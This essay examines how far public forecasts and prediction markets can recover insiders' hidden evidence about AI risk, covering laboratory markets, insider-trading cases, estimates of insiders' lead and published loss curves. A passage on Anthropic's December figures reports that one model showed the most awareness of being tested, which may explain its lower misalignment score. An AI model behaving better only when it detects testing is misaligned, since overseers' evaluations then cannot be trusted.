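In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested this idea with certificates that paid one of three amounts, depending on a random draw. Before trading began, they told half the traders one of the two outcomes that had not occurred, and told the other half the second. No trader knew which outcome had been drawn, but the traders together had enough information to work it out.

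For example, suppose a certificate is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490 francs (the laboratory's currency), and its true value is 50. Traders who know it isn't 240 value it at 270, the average of 50 and 490. Those who know it isn't 490 value it at 145. Anyone who knew it wasn't 50 would pay up to 365. If nobody bids between 270 and 365, an attentive trader can infer that nobody has the clue ruling out 50, so the certificate must be worth 50.

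Prices came close to the true value when a certificate was worth the same to every trader. When traders received different payouts from the same certificate, they pooled very little of their information. They pooled it much better when each outcome had its own certificate, even with the same mix of payouts.

Later researchers have had trouble getting the same results. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) repeated the successful markets with 144 students and four times as much data. Predictions that assumed full pooling did no better overall than those that assumed traders used only their own clues or bid with extreme caution. One certificate should have sold for 230 francs when its outcome occurred. The original traders reached an average of 215 by their last attempt, but the new ones reached only 98. The new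 traders also paid an average of 69 and 78 francs for the same certificate in the last two rounds, when it was worthless.

In a later paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet and colleagues did find robust pooling when they combined features of the original markets in a new way, but they concluded that people should expect it only in limited circumstances.

Even a perfect market can't reveal information that no trader has. If the experimenters had told every trader only that the certificate wasn't worth 490 francs, the best possible price would have been 145. That price would have been off by 95 francs whether the certificate was worth 50 or 240, and more traders wouldn't have helped.

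### Errors that averaging can't remove

The same limit applies to forecasts of AI risk. Suppose a model's true risk level, on some numerical scale, has a variance of 1 before anyone sees evidence about it. A published test measures the risk with an error that also has a variance of 1. When the uncertainties follow normal distributions, the variance left after seeing the evidence is

1 / (1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5

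That figure doesn't depend on how many people read the published test. An insider also sees a private test whose error has a variance of only 0.25, which leaves

1 / (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/0.25) = 0.17

People also make personal errors, for example by misreading a chart or forecasting in a gloomy mood. If these errors are independent and each has a variance of 0.5, the average of *N* forecasts has a squared error of 0.5 + 0.5/*N* for outsiders and 0.17 + 0.5/*N* for insiders.

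| Number of forecasts averaged | Squared error, outsiders | Squared error, insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Three outsiders together do as well as one insider, an employee with privileged access, so a larger crowd of sensible outsiders can do better. But two insiders together have an average squared error of 0.42, which is lower than any crowd of outsiders can reach.

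The spread of opinion in a crowd is a poor guide to this shared error. For 100 outsiders, a standard calculation based on the spread of their forecasts gives a typical error of about 0.07 for the average. That calculation includes only personal errors, and the true figure is about 0.71, ten times as large. So when hundreds of experts broadly agree about AI risk in a survey, the result may be much less certain than it looks.

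Selective disclosure makes matters worse. Suppose companies publish flattering results, so that the published test reads 0.5 too low. If nobody allows for this, each outsider's best estimate will be 0.25 too low, and so will the crowd's average.

Outsiders can do better by gathering new evidence. Four more public tests, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, would reduce the remaining variance to 0.17, the same as for insiders. Funding tests of released models can therefore reduce uncertainty that surveying more experts can't. But outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself.

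### Counting the same evidence many times

Combining opinions can even make a forecast worse if the reader counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose ten analysts write about the same published test, and a reader treats their articles as ten independent tests. The reader gives the test a weight of 10/11 instead of the correct 1/2. The reader then becomes much too confident, believing the remaining variance is only 0.09, while the true squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

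Readers of AI news can easily count the same evidence more than once. If five outlets repeated Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast, someone who read all five would still have seen only one piece of evidence.

Averaging can also leave a forecast too close to 50%. Suppose five people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all five clues should say about 99%, because each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3 and all five together multiply them by about 69. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by extremising, or moving a crowd's average further from 50%.

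If the five people had all found the same clue, 70% would already be right and extremising would be a mistake. The right adjustment depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Researchers can estimate that adjustment from past questions whose answers they know, but one that worked for elections could be much too strong for questions about AI companies, where forecasters rely on the same few documents.

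Extremising also can't recover evidence that nobody in the crowd had. In the earlier example of a thousand models, the public gives every model a 4.8% risk of serious harm, while insiders know that the risk is 2% for 900 of them and 30% for the other 100. One common form of extremising squares the odds, which would cut the public forecast to about 0.25%. The public would then expect two or three harms instead of 48, and still couldn't tell which models were dangerous. Its forecast would be slightly more accurate for the 900 safer models but less accurate for the 100 dangerous ones, and the typical (root-mean-square) gap from insiders would grow from 8.4 percentage points to about 9.6.

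### When a few insiders join the group

Some forecasters in a crowd may have inside knowledge, but averaging their forecasts with everyone else's mostly hides it. If five of 100 forecasters know that a model did badly in its test and therefore say 30%, while the other 95 say 4.8%, the average is 6.1% and the median is still 4.8%. A reader could learn more from the individual forecasts, which would show the small cluster at 30%, but those five could also be unusually anxious outsiders.

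An experiment that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985 gives reason to doubt that discussion would solve this problem, even though the five could explain themselves. Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student body president. One candidate was the best when judged on all the information. When every student had read all of it, more than four in five groups chose that candidate.

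In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, a setup psychologists call a hidden profile. The four students still had all the information between them, but fewer than one in five of these groups chose the best candidate. The students tended to discuss information they already shared and to defend the preferences they had brought with them.

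Arithmetic explains part of the result. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. In a panel of ten, the chance rises to 97% for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact only one member knows.

The students were free to tell each other everything, but an AI company employee on an expert panel may be under a confidentiality agreement, so the chance that they mention a decisive test result could be close to zero. The chair can ask each member what they know that others may not, but this would probably help only in the students' case.

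### What people can learn from each other's forecasts

An insider who can't describe the evidence may still be able to share a probability. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same assumptions, and each one's probability is common knowledge (both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on), their probabilities must be equal, even if they haven't shared their evidence. In the example of a thousand models, an outsider who trusts an insider's forecast of 30% should adopt it without seeing the test.

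In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two people could reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising them after each announcement. If there are finitely many possible states of the world, they must agree after a finite number of rounds. But they may agree on the wrong probability, even when their combined evidence would settle the question.

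Suppose two AI companies' agents help run the same electricity grid. Each company has chosen a rule for its agents to follow when two agents send conflicting instructions. Under rule A, the first instruction takes priority, and under rule B, the last one does. An accident will happen only if the companies have chosen different rules. Each company was equally likely to choose either rule, and each keeps its choice secret.

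| Company 1's rule | Company 2's rule | Accident? | Forecast by insider at company 1 | Forecast by insider at company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | No | 50% | 50% |
| A | B | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| B | A | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| B | B | No | 50% | 50% |

Each insider has half the information needed to predict whether there will be an accident, but still has to put the chance at 50%. They learn nothing by telling each other their forecasts, however often they do it. If a prediction market also prices the accident at 50%, neither insider expects to profit by trading, so the price doesn't move. Yet a regulator who saw both companies' files would know whether there was going to be an accident.

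The example depends on each company having exactly a 50% chance of choosing rule A. If the chance were 60%, the first insider would forecast 40% after seeing rule A and 60% after seeing rule B. The second insider could work out the first company's rule from that forecast and would then know the answer. If the chance were 51%, the first insider's forecast would be either 49% or 51%. The insiders could still find the answer by honestly exchanging exact forecasts, but in a real market, ordinary price movements would probably hide a difference that small.

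### Which questions a market can answer

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies the contracts for which this failure can't happen. Ostrovsky calls a contract separable if, roughly, whenever the traders' starting beliefs leave its value uncertain, at least one trader has some chance of holding private information that would justify moving the price. The price of a separable contract approaches the value implied by everyone's combined information as trading nears its end. This holds even if traders try to hide what they know for a while, because as long as the price is wrong, someone can expect to profit by correcting it.

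The contract on the grid accident isn't separable, but a contract that pays only if company 1 uses rule A and company 2 uses rule B is. Its price starts at 25%. An insider who knows that company 1 uses rule A has a reason to push the price up to 50%, and an insider at company 2 can then push it to 100% or zero. With one such contract for each row of the table, the public could work out the risk of an accident from the prices. A market on AI risk should therefore include contracts on specific facts that individual insiders know, as well as on the danger itself.

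When only one trader has private information, every contract is separable. So a market could, in principle, reveal a single company's hidden test result if someone who knew it were free to trade. Most of the private evidence described in earlier sections is of this kind.

Ostrovsky's result requires traders to start from the same beliefs and treat probabilities as exact. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that separable contracts can fail to pool information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. In an experiment that confirmed this, the starting price also affected how much information traders pooled. Few people have precise beliefs about AI catastrophes, so markets on them seem likely to have this problem. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) add that a small change in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable.

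The cost of evidence sets another limit. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if everyone could read all the evidence from the price, nobody would pay to collect it, and the price would then have nothing to reveal. In their model, traders buy evidence until those who have it do no better, after paying for it, than those who only watch the price. At that point

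variance left for someone who sees only the price = *e*^(2*ac*) × variance left for someone with the evidence

where *c* is the cost of the evidence and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. In the earlier example, someone with the private test has a remaining variance of 0.17. If *ac* is 0.1, someone who watches the price has a variance of 0.20, which is nearly as good. If *ac* is 0.3, the figure is 0.30. Above about 0.55, nobody buys the evidence and the public is left with 0.5, as if there were no market.

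Employees of an AI company see much of this evidence in the course of their work. The main drawback for them is that they may face consequences if they use it.

### Bets by people with inside knowledge

The legal risk of betting on confidential information has risen sharply. In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a Google software engineer with using confidential company data to bet on Polymarket, a prediction market. They alleged that he risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Two of the three charges carry a maximum of 20 years in prison. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), it was the first such case against an employee of a public company. In September he asked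 the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

OpenAI has fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not reveal what the bets were about. The report also described 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around events at OpenAI. Apple restricted its employees' use of prediction markets in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

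The platforms have had a mixed attitude toward insiders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal". But Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi fined one of YouTube star MrBeast's video editors $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos.

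Some insiders probably still trade. In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The traders may have had inside information or just guessed well.

The same doubt applies to a larger set of bets on military events. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* identified 152 accounts that specialised in one or two kinds of market, won at least 75% of their longshot bets and together made more than $8 million. Selecting accounts because they won will always include some that were lucky. But more than half of these accounts had placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening, as one would expect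 of people who joined to use a particular piece of information.

None of these cases is known to involve evidence about AI safety. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the Google engineer's alleged bets were on search trends. Release dates also attract plenty of money. One Polymarket contract on when Google would release Gemini 3.0 drew about $6 million in trades from 3,568 traders, according to Struct, a website that tracks such markets. An insider can bet on a release date and collect within days. Prices may therefore reflect some hidden knowledge about when a model will come out, but they are much less likely to reflect any about how dangerous it is.

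### Small markets and catastrophes that never pay out

An insider needs someone to trade with, but outsiders who suspect that the other side knows more have good reason to stay away. A market on an obscure safety question may therefore have almost no trade. A sponsor can solve this by subsidising the market through a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson designed. Anyone may replace the current forecast with their own, and the sponsor pays them according to how much they improved it.

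Under the simplest version of the rule, a trader who knows that the right probability is *q* and finds the market at *p* can expect to earn a fixed sum times (*q* − *p*)². Suppose the fixed sum is $10,000 and the market forecast is a 4.8% risk for each of the thousand models. An insider who knows that a model did badly in its test can expect to earn about $635 by moving the forecast to 30%. An insider who knows that a model did well can expect to earn only about $8 by moving the forecast to 2%.

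The average profit per model is about $71, which is $10,000 times the expected squared gap between insiders and the public. A market therefore pays most where hidden evidence matters most, which is an advantage over a survey. But few employees would risk their job, let alone a criminal charge, for $635. The sponsor would have to raise the fixed sum from $10,000 to about $19 million for a single model to offer an insider as much as the Google engineer allegedly made.

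The buyer of a prediction market contract on an AI catastrophe can't collect if the catastrophe kills them or wrecks the financial system. The contract is therefore worth almost nothing even to someone who puts the risk at 50%, so buyers won't push a low price up.

Sellers have little reason to push down a price that is too high, either. Suppose the market puts the risk of catastrophe over the next 20 years at 5%, and a trader is certain that it won't happen. The trader can pay 95 cents now for a contract that pays $1 in 20 years if there has been no catastrophe. The return is about 0.26% a year, far less than a savings account usually pays. Unless the platform pays interest on the stake, nobody has a good reason to correct the price, even if it is well above or below what informed people believe.

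Forecasting contests that award points instead of money avoid the problem with interest but not the one with survival. If anyone is alive to score a question about human extinction, then extinction hasn't happened, so a forecast of zero scores best.

Bets on shorter-term questions about smaller events, such as whether a company will report a serious security incident by June, pay out properly. However, the outcome of such a bet depends on what the company reports. An insider who knew of an incident that the company planned to keep quiet would bet on "no", which would lower the price even though the insider's evidence should make the public more worried.

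A company could avoid this by running a market among its own staff and settling the contracts from its private records. Ostrovsky reports that Ford, Chevron and General Electric have used internal markets, and Corgnet and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft have too. Employees could bet on hidden test results, and the company could publish the price without revealing the evidence behind it. The company would have to commit to publishing on a fixed schedule, because otherwise it could withhold an alarming price just as it can withhold an alarming test result.

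## How far ahead of the public insiders are

Outsiders can't recover hidden evidence by combining their opinions, but companies eventually publish a good deal of it, so what the public is missing can be described as a lag in months. Several estimates from 2026 come to two or three months, but they measure different things, and on some subjects the public was much further behind.

### The crystal ball

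Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made the broadest estimate in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He estimated that the private information he would see as an employee of a frontier company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would help him make AI go well as much as knowing now everything he will know 2.5 months from now. The median view among the AI company staff he had asked was similar, though he would have liked someone to do a proper survey.

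Shlegeris is better informed than a typical outsider because he talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time, hears rumours, and is sometimes told what seem to be important trade secrets. An official or journalist without those contacts is probably further behind, but Shlegeris doesn't estimate by how much.

The crystal ball can show him only what he will eventually find out, while an employee also learns things that never become public. The 2.5-month figure therefore compares the value of two kinds of knowledge. It doesn't mean that everything an employee knows today will be public in 2.5 months.

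Employees see their own company's secrets but have to wait for news of its rivals, although some companies are good at tracking rumours about competitors. Companies also keep information from their own staff. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a researcher like him doesn't.

Shlegeris thinks the most important private knowledge is about safety. Employees know much more than the public about how their company trains models to behave well, which problems come up, and how it prevents misuse. For example, very little is public about how companies train a model's character, or how they combine safety training with the training that makes models more capable. Employees can also see how colleagues react to evidence of misalignment. Some employees he knows had moderately changed their views on misalignment because of inside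 information, while others said it had made little difference.

In his view, early knowledge of what models can do matters less now that companies release most models soon after finishing them. Insiders can also be as surprised as everyone else. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most employees of American companies had apparently expected.

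Shlegeris gives the least weight to secrets about algorithms and model design, though a few have been important. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. Outsiders could have used these laws to predict progress. But models with open weights aren't far behind the best closed ones, despite being trained with less computing power and worse data, which suggests that the closed companies have few big secrets left. He concedes that this comparison favors the open models, because their developers probably train them partly on the output of closed ones.

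He expected insiders' overall lead to shrink at first, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly, but thought it could grow later. If one company pulled well ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, it would have less reason to release its best model and could keep it for internal use. Insiders might also gossip less. Progress would be faster by then, so a two-month delay would leave outsiders unaware of much more than it does now.

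### Models the public can't use yet

For capabilities alone, release dates give a more concrete measure. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Staff didn't have the finished product for all of that time, but they could tell that the model was much better than its predecessors. An early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was known as Q* and existed by November 2023, ten months before o1's release.

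The delays have become shorter. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks when it published the model's test results in April 2026, although Shlegeris puts the interval at one month. The public could then read about the model's capabilities, though most people still couldn't use it.

METR's tests in early 2026 also suggest a fairly short lead. All four companies confirmed that the models they shared were their best at the time. METR found that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of METR's report. METR examined the internal models between February 16 and March 16, so publicly documented models caught up within nine to thirteen weeks at most. They may have done so much sooner, since METR didn't report when the gap closed.

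Outsiders can also guess a good deal about a hidden model by extrapolating from the trend in public ones. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. The results were still consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, as was a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. But METR used only 38 software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the test could have missed a larger jump.

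By the end of the year, the gap between Anthropic's internal models and those its customers could use had probably grown. On December 4 the company published scores for three unreleased models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR had used to measure the company's progress. The models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, so the company's staff had a model that scored 6.9 points higher than any that customers could use.

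We need a rate of progress to convert points into months. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's November chart and used a recent trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, 6.9 points is about 2.9 months of progress, or about 2.4 months at the 34.8 points a year that dprkay found for Anthropic's Opus models.

Two earlier unreleased models in METR's chart were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same date, a lead dprkay equates to three weeks. A lead that grew from three weeks to nearly three months would fit Shlegeris's long-term prediction. But the scores have wide margins of error and cover only a few models from one company. A company also extends its lead when it spends more time on safety tests, so a longer lead isn't necessarily a sign of secrecy.

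Anthropic published the November model's score within about five weeks, much less time than the public waited for an equally good model. Outsiders now know roughly how well the model does on benchmarks, but they can't test it themselves.

### From months to capability

METR measures AI progress partly by time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds for unreleased models, a lead of *t* months over public models multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*t*/3.6).

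| Estimate | What it measures | Lead | Increase in time horizon at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Start of internal use to published test results | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.3 times |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Value of one company's private information to a well-connected outsider | 2.5 months | 1.6 times |
| METR, early 2026 | Four companies' internal models compared with publicly documented ones | At most 3 months | At most 1.8 times |
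| Anthropic, November 2026 | Best internal model compared with best released one | 2.9 months | 1.7 times |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | End of pretraining to release | 7 months | 3.8 times |
| o1, 2023–24 | Early version to release | 10 months | 7 times |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 show what delays of that length would mean today. The actual gaps were smaller because progress was slower then. The figure for Shlegeris is also only a conversion of the months he gave, since most of the knowledge he values isn't about capabilities.

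The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November. With a 2.5-month lead, insiders would have a model that could handle tasks of about 44 hours. The ratio between the two is more reliable than either number. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the ratio for a 2.5-month lead between about 1.5 and 1.7. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 44 hours could be 19 or 101.

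Recruitment could bias the doubling time as well. If METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether it had.

None of this can be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A time horizon that is 1.6 times as long doesn't make a model 1.6 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on whether the model tries to do harm, who can use it, and whether anyone would notice and stop it.

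More capable models can even look safer. Anthropic's December figures include an automated audit that scored four models for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had a larger and stronger base model, according to 机器之心. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour. An outsider who knew only that the company had a stronger unreleased model couldn't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of alignment risk.

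A forecaster who knows that companies have unreleased models will already have allowed for them, and one who hasn't may still not be far off. If someone gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, spread evenly over time, and then learns that the companies are 2.5 months further along than expected, moving every date forward by 2.5 months raises the chance to only about 10.2%. But private evidence that a company's alignment training didn't work could easily double or triple the estimate without changing any model's time horizon.

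### The published loss curves

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 offer a rare chance to check what outsiders had missed. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. It doesn't capture what the model gains afterwards, when the developer uses reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems and acting as an assistant.

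A company can also express loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, those losses correspond to about 2.5 and 2.1 options.

OpenAI published its curve on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. He thought publishing them was still justified because the industry urgently needed shared safety measures, and he suggested that companies use loss to set common limits on progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) then called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why it would not.

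Anthropic did both on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) described publishing the company's curve as "responding in kind". OpenAI's disclosure had made Anthropic's silence more conspicuous, and streetcar companies began to publish their earnings in a similar way.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give from four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

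Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's unreleased November model out when calculating their rate of progress, so the rate can be used to estimate how far ahead the model was. Its loss was 0.732, 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. At their rate of 0.156 a year, that is about 2.2 months of progress, similar to the lead at Anthropic.

Measurement problems may partly explain the shape of OpenAI's curve. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen data was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change but mentions another possible problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into pieces, and the figures may not account for that. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some early progress and made the old trend look too flat. But the tokenizer changed about two years before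 the bend, so it couldn't have caused the steep fall in 2026.

In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argued that public information already explained most of the jump. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it hadn't previously been able to use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time for a large training run. gw didn't claim to have proved this, but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

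Anthropic's curve gives this argument some support. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or by about 0.02 a year. The unreleased November model had a loss of 0.225, which implies a fall of about 0.04 a year since April. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. The companies used different data, so the levels can't be compared. But according to Techkoll, METR thinks the curves' shapes may differ partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this if much of OpenAI's jump was catching up.

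But gw offered the explanation after seeing the curve. Outsiders could learn from Brockman's remark that something had improved, but not that loss would start to fall several times as fast. A forecast of the size of the change, made in March, would be much better evidence that the public already knew enough. Whether the company was catching up or had made a lasting improvement in its research matters for forecasts, because a company can catch up only once, whereas a lasting improvement would continue to reduce loss.

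**Why other measures show no matching break.** If pretraining improved so suddenly, we might expect models' abilities to have done the same. Yet METR found no break at the corresponding time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own METR Capability Index. Anthropic's figures show why loss and ability can come apart:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
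|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, because OpenAI was improving its models through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit.

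On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the missing break. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. The capability indices let models write as much as they need, so models that get better at this can score higher on benchmarks even when loss hardly changes. According to Techkoll, the researchers think the balance between better pretraining and better use of output has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Rapid gains from reasoning could have hidden slow gains from pretraining in 2024 and 2025, and faster gains from pretraining could have taken over in 2026 without a visible bend in the overall trend.

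The researchers call this a possible explanation, and it appeared in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The figures in the table are consistent with it. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, but the score rose by only 27. Either better pretraining now adds fewer points, or some other source of progress has slowed. However, a single pair of models is a weak basis for the rate, and GPT-4.5 may have improved on GPT-4o in other ways.

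Public benchmarks do show earlier breaks in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that hasn't been a focus of recent reinforcement learning.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had its own in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. The change at Anthropic is visible in public scores even when internal models are left out, and nostalgebraist suspects it came from the same kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI had adopted a year earlier. If so, outsiders had the evidence for the acceleration METR reported in November, but disagreed about its cause.

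Outsiders could see what OpenAI's released models could do, but not that more of the improvement was coming from pretraining. The curve bent in February 2026, and this became public about nine months later, in late November. The public's true lag was longer, because METR dated the models by their release, and OpenAI's staff would have seen the loss during training.

Outsiders had also generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic revealed on December 4 that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, and often far fewer. Anyone who had judged the company's efficiency from an inflated estimate would have thought its methods worse than they were. The error matters in practice because laws in California and New York use 10^26 as the threshold for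 a frontier model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25.

Some of this information may have been in the evidence METR had to leave out of its November assessment. Nathan Calvin, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted version contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside knowledge. If he was right, the public got part of the missing evidence within a month.

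Future loss curves may be less trustworthy if companies adopt Pachocki's limits. A developer close to a limit could change the last stage of pretraining to make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. Kaplan points out that this would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. By contrast, a company that wanted to understate its score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result. Outsiders who use loss to track hidden progress can therefore put more trust in the figures from 2026, which the companies recorded before anyone had a reason to make them look bad.

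## How public forecasts of AI have fared, and how much hidden evidence explains

Since 2022, researchers have asked people outside AI companies for numerical forecasts about AI. Enough of the questions now have answers to show how far off these forecasters were without the companies' evidence. They mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but secrecy explains only part of the error.

### Forecasts that have come due

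The largest early set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI and pandemics, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

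| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the four surprises are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons.

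Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The last column below shows the change they expected as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a lower figure means they expected too little change.

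| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
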